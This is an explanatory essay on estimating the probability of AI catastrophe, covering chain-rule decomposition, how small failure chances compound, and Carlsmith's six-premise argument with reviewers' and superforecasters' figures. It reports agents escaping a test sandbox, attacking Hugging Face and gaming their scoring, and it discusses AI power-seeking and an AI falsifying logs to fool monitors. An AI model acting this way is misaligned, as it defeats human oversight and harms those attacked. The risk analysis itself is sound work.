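# Estimating the chance of AI catastrophe from its parts, and whether many small difficulties add up to probable failure

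## What an estimate of AI catastrophe claims and why people split it into parts

Many researchers who worry that advanced artificial intelligence could end in disaster estimate how likely that is, a number informally known as P(doom). It is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Some people state this probability directly, while others split the question into conditions, give each condition its own probability and combine the results. Engineers do the same for nuclear reactors, because too few meltdowns have happened to estimate their probability from past frequency.

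Splitting the estimate into parts has not produced agreement. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, treated catastrophe as an event that requires several steps and estimated its chance at about 5%. Nate Soares, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue goals that their makers or humanity would accept), treated success as the event that requires several things to go right, and put the chance of catastrophe at over 90%. They hold much the same views about the facts, including that machines far more capable than people are possible, that companies have strong reasons to build them, and that making them safe is an unsolved problem. Part of the gap between their estimates comes from arithmetic, which is easier to see in an example that nobody has strong feelings about.

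### One journey, written two ways

Suppose a woman has a job interview in another city. She needs her bus to come on time, the bus to reach the station before her train leaves, and the train to arrive on schedule. Her credence in the first of these, meaning her degree of belief in it stated as a probability, is 0.9. For the connection she asks a slightly different question: supposing the bus does come on time, how likely is it to get her to the station? She says 0.8. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened, written P(B|A). For the train, supposing that both earlier steps went well, she says 0.75. The chain rule combines the three:

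P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54

The rule holds whether or not the events are independent, as long as each probability after the first is conditional on the steps before it. It is easy to use an unconditional probability by mistake. Suppose the train is on time on only 68% of all mornings, because the snow that delays the bus also delays the train. If she multiplies by 0.68 instead of 0.75, she counts the snow twice and gets 0.49, which is too low.

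Getting to the interview is a conjunctive outcome, meaning that several conditions must all hold, while missing it is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several events is enough. Both describe the same morning, so their probabilities must sum to 1. The bus may not come on time (0.1), it may come on time but miss the connection (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), or she may catch the train and the train may run late (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.18). These add up to a 0.46 chance of missing the interview, which matches the 0.54 chance of getting there. So for someone who is consistent, listing what could go wrong instead of what must go right cannot by itself change the answer.

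Leaving something off the list can change the answer. Suppose the woman has a neighbour who could drive her on half of the mornings when public transport fails. She now misses the interview only if the bus or train fails (0.46) and the neighbour is then unavailable (0.5), so the probability falls to 0.23. Missing it has become a conjunctive outcome with a disjunctive one inside it. If she had considered only the bus and the train, her estimate of failure would have been twice as high as it should be. If she had remembered the neighbour but forgotten that her alarm clock is unreliable, it would have been too low. Calling AI catastrophe "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" therefore settles very little by itself. Carlsmith's steps and Soares's requirements could all be correct, and either list could still omit a safeguard or another way to fail.

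### What the number is a probability of

Estimates of AI catastrophe are often less definite than an estimate of whether she will get to her interview, which has a date, a place and an outcome everyone would agree on afterwards.

Estimates of AI catastrophe differ in the outcomes they count. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But "catastrophic" there could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion, so those answers are not forecasts of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a higher threshold. It calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population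 and recovery remains possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. From here on, catastrophe means human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future, except where a source uses the word differently. This definition can still cause confusion because it covers two outcomes, and a person may think extinction unlikely but permanent loss of control quite likely.

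The date matters about as much. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses that wording in its body, but the summary at the top has "this decade", which then had about four years left. Spread evenly, a 10% risk is about 1% a year over ten years and about 2.6% a year over four. Someone who believed the higher figure would have reason to act much more urgently.

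Estimates also rest on different assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and named no date in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone confident that governments will intervene could accept Williams's estimate and still think extinction unlikely.

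The most important assumption an estimate can make or leave out is that advanced AI gets built. Suppose one researcher gives a 25% chance that it is built by some date and a 40% chance that it leads to catastrophe if so. Another gives 90% and 11%. If neither sees any risk of AI catastrophe without advanced AI, both will report about 10% on a survey. But the first thinks advanced AI is unlikely and very dangerous, while the second thinks it is nearly certain and probably harmless. If both learned tomorrow that it had been built, the first would raise their estimate to 40% and the second would barely change theirs.

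### How far apart the undivided estimates are

In most surveys, respondents estimate the overall probability of catastrophe in one step. AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned AI researchers since 2016, ran the largest recent survey, its fourth, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The general question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It had no time limit, and respondents were not told to assume that advanced AI exists. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three wordings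 of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doesn't show how much these people disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, almost certainly the same one, as 1%, 10% and 25%. Even among the middle half of respondents, then, estimates differ by up to a factor of twenty-five.

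Some of this comes from how the question is worded and who is asked. In the previous round, in 2023, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the general question. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the survey team as saying that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in that round put the chance above 10%, depending on the wording. The choice of audience can make a much larger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5%, on an adapted version of the same question, among people about to attend a Harvard event on the subject that they had chosen to come to. Selection may also lower the estimates in the AI Impacts sample, which probably has too few people from the leading AI companies because, as Portfolio notes, those companies publish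 less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its addresses.

People estimating the risk need to agree on the outcome and date, but most of their disagreement remains when they do. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three professors of mathematics at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, gave 60 to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. Fifty people is a small sample, but their answers differ too much for a vague question to explain.

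### What splitting buys, and what it costs

A better reason to split an estimate into parts is that it may show where people disagree, which a list of overall probabilities cannot. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, but did not ask them for a probability of doom. The groups gave similar ratings to the statement that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, with averages of 3.71 for safety researchers, 3.35 for academics and 3.36 for people in industry. They differed more on the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", where safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, so their averages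 rest on perhaps ten people. Still, if the pattern is real, these groups would do better to debate whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI than whether AI will develop dangerous drives.

Splitting also allows different people to judge different parts. People who study the chip industry are best placed to judge whether companies will have enough chips by 2035, and machine-learning researchers are best placed to judge whether a training method gives a system the goals its makers intended. Neither group specializes in whether governments would shut down a profitable system after a bad accident. Anyone who gives a single number for the whole has to answer all of these questions, most of them outside their expertise. People can also know little about ideas close to their own field. Of Field's respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in many arguments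 for catastrophe. It is the idea that AI systems with quite different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

Splitting an estimate into parts lets people check some of the parts early, an advantage that seems to me the hardest to get any other way. If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it, but a forecast that AI systems will break out of limits people set for them can be checked well before then. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it.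 Someone whose estimate includes a step about systems escaping their limits has reason to raise the probability of that step. They have much less reason to raise the probability of a later step, that such systems could hold out against a determined human response, because the incident is hardly evidence about that. If they had only a single overall number, it would be far from clear how much to change it.

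Splitting an estimate into parts doesn't help if people choose the probabilities to suit a conclusion they already hold. Field found that respondents' answers fell into two clusters. Those who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could switch it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. These beliefs may reasonably go together, but a person could also start from a general feeling that the danger is exaggerated and let it determine every answer. The six or seven probabilities would then contain no more information than the feeling did.

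Even someone who judges each part honestly has more chances to err when there are more parts. The woman with the interview put her chance of arriving by bus and train at 54%. Suppose she is slightly gloomy and sets each of her three probabilities a tenth too low: 0.81 instead of 0.9, 0.72 instead of 0.8, and 0.675 instead of 0.75. A friend checking these one at a time would probably accept them all, but their product is 39%. If she instead set the probabilities a tenth too low for three steps that must all happen for her to *miss* the interview, she would be too optimistic.

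## How small chances of failure add up

The woman's journey to her interview had only three steps, but an effort to make advanced AI safe might face ten or twenty difficulties, any one of which could ruin it. A careful person might consider each difficulty, decide that it will probably work out, and give it a 10% chance of ruining the effort. Whether the effort as a whole will probably work out also depends on how many difficulties there are, how they are related and whether the effort has backups.

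### At least one fatal difficulty

Number the difficulties in the order in which the effort meets them. Let f1 be the chance that the first is fatal, f2 the chance that the second is fatal supposing that the effort got past the first, and so on up to fn. The chance of getting past the first is 1 − f1. By the chain rule, the chance of getting past the first two is (1 − f1)(1 − f2), and the chance of getting past all n is the product of n such terms. In every other case at least one difficulty was fatal, so:

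P(at least one is fatal) = 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2)…(1 − fn)

Like the chain rule, this formula does not require the difficulties to be independent. When all the f's are equal, the totals are:

| Chance that each difficulty is fatal | 5 difficulties | 10 difficulties | 20 difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

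A person can reasonably expect to get past each of ten difficulties and still expect the effort as a whole to fail. For a 90% chance of getting past all ten, the chance of failing at each one would have to be about 1%.

AI agents may fail at long tasks in roughly this way. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used test results from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. He found that success rates fell with task length about as they would if an agent ran the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, counted in the time a human would need. An agent that succeeds half the time at a one-hour task should then succeed a quarter of the time at a two-hour task, and 80% of the time at a task about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data,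 the measured lengths were 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%. That ratio is closer to a quarter than a third, but the difference is within the margin of error. Ord did not formally test the fit and calls the result suggestive.

Human success rates in the same data fell more slowly. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk would leave them with about 6% at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. One explanation Ord offers is that people are better at repairing their earlier mistakes, though grouping people of different ability could produce the same pattern. If repair is the explanation, it matters for estimates of catastrophe too. Suppose each of ten difficulties has a 10% chance of going wrong, but people can repair half of what goes wrong. Then f is 5%, and the total chance of failure is 40% instead of 65%.

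### When plain addition is close enough

Adding ten 10% chances of failure gives 100%, which is too high. The sum applies the second difficulty's 10% to every case, including those in which the first difficulty has already caused failure. For two difficulties with chances of failure f1 and f2, the correct total is f1 + f2 − f1 × f2. If both chances are 10%, the total is 19% instead of 20%.

Adding the chances of independent failures overstates the total only slightly when the total is small. Ten difficulties that each have a 1% chance of causing failure add up to 10%, while the exact figure is 9.6%. *Algorithmic Aspects of Todas Theorem* (2025), a computer science paper, shows that for independent, equally likely failures with an exact total of ε, the sum exceeds ε by at most −ln(1 − ε) − ε. This limit is about half a percentage point when the exact total is 10% and 19 points when it is 50%.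 When the total is near or above a half, it is therefore better to multiply the chances of avoiding each failure and subtract the result from 1.

The values of −ln(1 − f), where f is the chance of failing at a given difficulty, add up exactly to −ln of the chance of getting past all the difficulties, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A 10% difficulty contributes 0.105, so ten of them contribute 1.05, and the chance of success is e^(−1.05), or 0.35. When f is small, −ln(1 − f) is nearly equal to f, which is why simply adding the chances of failure is nearly right. When f is large, −ln(1 − f) grows much faster than f, reaching 0.69 at 50%, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

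Statisticians call the sum cumulative hazard, and it can be a better measure of progress than the probability itself. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable systems and research on safety. The main scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not offer as an estimate. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. In a milder scenario, the same policy lowers a 25% chance to 14%. The policy cuts cumulative hazard by about half in both scenarios, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the main one and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the milder one, even though the probability falls by 24 percentage points in the first and only 11 in the second.

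Dividing one difficulty into two should leave the cumulative hazard unchanged. If a 10% difficulty has two equally dangerous parts, each should get about 5.1%. Someone who gives each part 10% will reach 19%, although the difficulty is the same. The error is larger for someone who starts from ignorance about each part. In *Universal Doomsday* (2013), Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin consider civilizations that must survive N independent threats, and treat every survival rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each threat. The average chance of surviving one threat is then a half, and the chance of surviving all of them is 1/2^N, or about 3% for five threats. Anyone who starts this way can halve their estimate of the chance of survival by listing "war" as "nuclear war" and "other war". But a short list may leave out real threats. Gerig and his co-authors point out that nobody before the 1930s could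 have imagined the threat of nuclear war.

### When nobody knows how the difficulties are related

People often judge each difficulty by itself. For example, they might estimate a 10% chance that a safety method fails and a 10% chance that the money runs out, without asking how likely the money is to run out if the method works. These unconditional probabilities limit the total chance of failure but don't determine it exactly. The total is at least the largest single probability, because that difficulty alone causes failure that often, and at most the sum of all the probabilities, or 100% if the sum is greater.

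Ten difficulties that each have a 10% chance of being fatal can reach both limits. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, each difficulty is fatal in ten. If all ten difficulties are fatal in the same ten futures, the total chance of failure is 10%. If no two are fatal in the same future, it is 100%. The 65% in the table is the chance of failure if the difficulties are independent.

Assuming independence can therefore make the total chance of failure too low or too high. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) explains that when failures tend not to occur together, the true total can be at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the independent one. The ratio approaches that limit when there are many small chances that add up to 100%. When failures coincide, the overestimate has no fixed limit. If ten difficulties each have a 10% chance of causing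 failure and always coincide, the true total is 10%, but assuming independence gives 65%, or 88% for twenty difficulties. Difficulties that share a cause, such as too little time, tend to coincide. The underestimate, though limited, can still be serious for someone who cares about the chance of success. If the ten difficulties never coincide, that chance is zero rather than the 35% that independence implies.

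Even if someone checked all 45 pairs among the ten difficulties and found that, within each pair, one failure made the other neither more nor less likely, the ten might not be fully independent, because three or more failures could still be related. By Ramachandra and Natarajan's formula, the total chance of failure could still be as high as 91%. Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, considers a wider range of cases, in which each further failure adds to the damage but adds less when more has already gone wrong. He compares the worst expected damage under any kind of dependence with the worst possible when every pair is independent. With enough possible failures, the worst under any dependence can be up to about 1.58 times as large, so wrongly assuming that the pairs are independent can understate the worst expected damage by as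 large a factor as wrongly assuming full independence.

### One failure or all of them

In the cases so far, a single failure has been enough to ruin the effort. Engineers say such parts are in series. Safeguards are in parallel when any one of them is enough to prevent disaster. If ten parts each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance of disaster is 65% in series and one in ten billion in parallel. An argument that humanity has four "survival stories", or broad ways to come through the development of powerful AI, relies on the parallel arrangement.

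But independence matters far more when safeguards work in parallel. If each of ten safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail can be anything from zero to 10%. If an AI system can falsify a log file, ten monitoring programs that read that file will all miss the system's misbehaviour. Someone who assumed that the programs fail independently could then underestimate the chance that all ten fail by a factor of a billion.

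Most real projects combine the two arrangements. Suppose each of the ten difficulties has a backup plan that also fails 10% of the time, independently of everything else. Each difficulty then causes failure only 1% of the time, and the total chance of failure falls from 65% to just under 10%. If only five of the ten have a backup, the total is still 44%, nearly all of it from the five that have none. Adding a second backup to the five that already have one would hardly help.

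Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, gives an example in which the yearly risk shrinks over time. Someone keeps data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any year. With a single drive, the chance that the data last ten years is about 0.1%. If the owner instead adds one drive a year and replaces any that fail, there are two copies in the second year, three in the third, and so on. The data are lost only if every copy fails in the same year. If the drives fail independently, the chance of this halves with each added drive, and the data have about a 29% chance of surviving forever. But if there is also a fixed yearly chance, however small, that something such as a comet destroys all the copies at once, the data will eventually be lost.

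### Small risks repeated every year

A yearly risk accumulates over time, with each year as one part. The 2007 Stern Review of the economics of climate change assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year as an upper limit for its modelling. According to *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, that comes to 9.5% over a century. Adding up the yearly risks gives 10%, which is close. At 1% a year, however, addition gives 100% over a century, while the exact figure is 63%. Over ten thousand years, even 0.1% a year leaves humanity less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving, and any constant risk eventually brings that chance toward zero.

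A risk that falls over time need not add up to near-certain catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and falls by a tenth every year after that. Relative to the first year's risk, the years contribute 1, 0.9, 0.9², 0.9³ and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Eubanks calls this number the years at risk. The entire future is as dangerous as ten years at the starting rate, which gives a total risk of about 9.6%. If the risk instead falls by only a hundredth every year, there are a hundred years at risk, and the total is 63%.

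The total chance of catastrophe stays below 100% only if the hazard falls fast enough. If the hazard is half its starting value in the second year, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the yearly hazards add up without limit, and catastrophe is certain eventually. It can still take a very long time. If the hazard starts at 1%, the accumulated risk after a million years is only about 13%.

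Gan separates two kinds of AI risk. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous system is in use, while step risk comes with each advance in capability, however quickly or slowly the advance is made. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the arrival of AI far more capable than people as a step, and suggests that its risk might start at 50% and fall by about one percentage point with each year of alignment research. It would therefore be a mistake to count a step risk again every year. On these numbers, which are rough guesses, waiting one year would lower the step risk from 50% to 49% but expose humanity to another year of whatever other risks it faces. The delay would reduce the total risk only if those other risks come to less than about 2% a year.

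### When every part is off in the same direction

If every f rises by a small amount d, the total rises by about n × d × (1 − f)^(n−1). The last factor is the chance of getting past all the other difficulties, and it appears because a more dangerous difficulty makes no difference to an effort that would have failed anyway. Three lists with nearly the same total can therefore differ greatly in how much a shared error of two percentage points matters:

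| Difficulties | Each 2 points lower | As stated | Each 2 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20% | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| 10 of 10% | 57% | 65% | 72% |
| 20 of 5% | 46% | 64% | 77% |

An error of two percentage points is a larger share of a 5% estimate than of a 20% one, and it is hard to see how anyone could reliably tell a 5% chance of failure from a 7% one. The problem is just as bad for people who expect success. Ten difficulties that each have a 1% chance of causing failure give a total chance of about 10%, and ten at 3% give 26%.

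When the total chance of failure is already high, it may seem less sensitive to the individual estimates than it is. With twenty difficulties that each have a 10% chance of causing failure, lowering each chance by two points gives a total of 81%, and raising each by two points gives 92%. Failure is probable either way, but the chance of success is 19% in the first case and 8% in the second, which should matter to a person deciding whether the effort is worth funding.

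Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. If five of the ten 10% difficulties are really 8% and the other five are really 12%, the total changes by only about a tenth of a percentage point. So someone whose estimates are careless but unbiased can still get a fairly good total, but someone who is slightly too gloomy or too cheerful about every difficulty will not. To be sure that the total for twenty equal difficulties is between 60% and 70%, you would have to know that each one's chance of causing failure is between about 4.5% and 5.8%.

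## Catastrophe as a chain of premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split AI catastrophe into six premises, all of which must come true by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He estimated each probability after the first on the assumption that the earlier premises hold, so he could multiply them by the chain rule. He considered only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and people permanently lose control of them.

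### The six premises and their probabilities

The first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what it would gain from power over people and its surroundings. Carlsmith gives this premise a 65% probability. He bases the number on forecasts of AI progress that he does not defend in the report, and he invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own.

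The second premise, to which Carlsmith assigns 80%, is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. He expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very useful for many tasks that people want done, and he thinks they may also appear unintentionally as systems become more sophisticated. He counts an incentive as existing even if no one wants the dangerous property. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialized systems can do the work instead.

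The third premise, which Carlsmith puts at 40%, is that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look good enough for somebody to deploy. A safe system here is one that would not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it met after deployment. The premise is false if the dangerous systems that are easy to build also look dangerous. Carlsmith's main reason to believe the premise is that developers select systems by how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. His main doubt is that safe systems may not be much harder to build. They have to behave well only in the situations they actually meet, training against visible power-seeking may remove much of the problem, and ordinary testing should expose many bad systems before anyone deploys them.

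The fourth premise is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives this a 65% chance. If the earlier premises hold, many companies and governments will be able to deploy such systems, and he expects the careless ones to put pressure on the rest. But he also expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react.

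Premise five is that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith gives this a 40% chance, the same as the third premise. A trillion dollars of damage is far from ending human control, and a frightening accident could lead to recalls, bans and international agreements. Carlsmith points to nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after well-known accidents, and to human cloning, which people have largely avoided. But he also thinks the world would be in serious trouble if AI systems were already causing damage on that scale and people did not know how to make them safe.

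The last premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it would drastically reduce the value of the futures still open to humanity. Carlsmith gives it 95% and admits to not having thought about it much. Someone could reject it by believing that the AI systems would do something good with the future. The product of all six is:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051

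The running product is 52% after two premises, 21% after three and 14% after four. Anyone who counts permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself can stop after the fifth premise, where the product is 5.4%.

Even for catastrophes of this kind, the product is a lower bound. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He does not count cases where AI gives the wrong people power, or where misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

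He also calls the estimate unstable. When he assigned low or high probabilities to every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Greater confidence in the first two premises can't fully explain the rise, because certainty in both would bring the product only to 9.9%. Unless the new figure includes paths to catastrophe outside the chain, he must have raised at least one of the later probabilities.

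### Three premises instead of six, and the same chain in reverse

Carlsmith worried that the number of premises might influence the answer, so in an appendix he cut the argument to three. They are that APS systems become possible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look worth deploying (35%), and that the unsafe ones disempower people on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in his longer argument because it is no longer conditional on strong incentives to build APS systems. Given his 80% chance of such incentives, the two figures agree if he would give the premise about 15% without them, since 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35.

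The shorter chain should give a probability at least as high as the longer one, because any future in which all six premises hold is also one in which all three hold. Instead, its probability is half a percentage point lower. Carlsmith regards differences of that size as noise, but this one can be traced to the merged last step. His six numbers imply that this step should get at least 23%, and he gave it 20%. Someone who merges several steps into one has to multiply their probabilities in their head.

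Carlsmith's original chain is in what he calls negative terms, with premises that lead to doom. He also restated both the short and longer versions in positive terms, as a series of ways for things to go well. In the short version, APS systems may not be possible by 2070 (35%). If they are, safe ones may not be much harder to build (65%). If they are much harder, the unsafe ones may still not disempower people on a catastrophic scale (80%). The chance that at least one of these holds is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.8, or about 95%. He chose the numbers to match the original chain, so their agreement is not independent evidence for its 5% chance of doom, but the restatement lets readers consider whether they believe the 95%. One commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* did not, and thought it was "an awful lot of confidence" that no such disaster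 would happen in half a century.

### The same premises in other hands

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft, and twelve agreed to have their probabilities published. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a ratio of almost four million. Half are 2% or lower.

The table shows three of these reviewers' estimates beside Carlsmith's. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo have both worked at OpenAI, and David Thorstad is a philosopher. The last column gives the median estimates of a group of superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasting records, who judged the same premises later.

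| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 25% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
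| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

Aschenbrenner gave the same numbers as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth premises, but his total was a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected APS systems to take longer and thought people would find it fairly easy to correct misbehaving ones. He also thought that even uncorrected systems would probably have values only subtly different from human ones, or perhaps better. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, reached almost the same total, 0.4%, by a different argument. He gave the third premise only 15%, because it might prove easy in practice to select systems that do not seek power. It would therefore take quite different evidence to change each reviewer's mind.

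Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because of two premises, the third and fifth. If he had given each Carlsmith's 40% and changed nothing else, his total would have been 0.7%, more than thirty thousand times higher. As a reviewer, he asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence toward seeking power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this idea and that none of its leading defences establishes one. There is a gap in the argument, because more power can be useful for most goals without every capable agent pursuing so much of it that humans lose control. But a claim with no good defence may still be true, and justifying a probability of one in a thousand takes much more than the lack of a defence.

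Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 21 percentage points above the product of his own premises. He may have been counting catastrophes that do not fit the chain, so the gap need not be a mistake. He also worried that splitting the argument into stages makes the estimates too low. Nate Soares, whose figure was the highest of the twelve, used only three numbers: 85% for APS systems, 95% for the difficulty of making them safe and 95% for catastrophe if both hold. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he praises the report as clear and well reasoned and agrees that the risk is at least 5%, but calls that number much too low. He also objects that survival, not catastrophe, requires many things to happen.

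### Where the superforecasters parted from Carlsmith

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited 21 superforecasters to review the report, ten of them with expertise in AI. They first answered the questions alone, in September 2022. The company then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another. Other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could revise their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith discusses the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

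The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that all three hold, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Including the fourth premise brings the superforecasters to 10% and Carlsmith to 14%, so both see a roughly one in ten chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Adding the fifth lowers these figures to 0.5% and 5.4%. If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's numbers for the last two premises, their product would have been 4%.

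Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people could recover from a very large failure. Another part, which has little to do with AI, is about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters gave that premise 40% and Carlsmith gave it 95%. He regards the question as substantially ethical, so he sees less reason to defer to them on it. Without that premise, the difference between the products falls from about 25-fold to about tenfold.

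When the superforecasters estimated the chance of all six premises together, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the chain pushed their estimates too low, because the median of a group's products can differ from the product of its medians even if every individual is consistent. In the first round, the product of the six medians was the higher figure, at 0.9%, while the median overall estimate was 0.3%.

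In that round, about a dozen of the 21 respondents gave an overall estimate equal to the product of their own six numbers, apart from rounding. They had presumably just multiplied, so their overall estimates don't independently test the method. But two of the AI experts gave overall estimates far above their own products. One gave 15% when the premises multiplied to 0.4%, and the other gave 5% when they multiplied to 0.007%. They may have had paths outside the chain in mind, or have misread one of the questions. If not, at least one of each expert's six numbers was much lower than what that expert believed.

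The superforecasters' estimate of the risk was also higher over a longer horizon. Good Judgment asked them for the chance that losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would end humanity or drastically curtail its potential by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070. Their median answer was 6%. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so this path alone contributes 2.4%, more than twice their total for the six premises. Yet they gave APS systems an 80% chance by the same date. Carlsmith notes that the answers are compatible because the two thresholds differ, but wonders whether the thresholds differ enough to justify such a large gap.

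He changed his own estimate only slightly in response. He had not found the written arguments very persuasive, he did not know how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was.

### Questions that could change someone's mind

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar split among 22 people it brought together to argue about AI risk. The concerned participants, all specialists in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. With a disagreement this wide, it would help to know which nearer-term events would change either side's mind.

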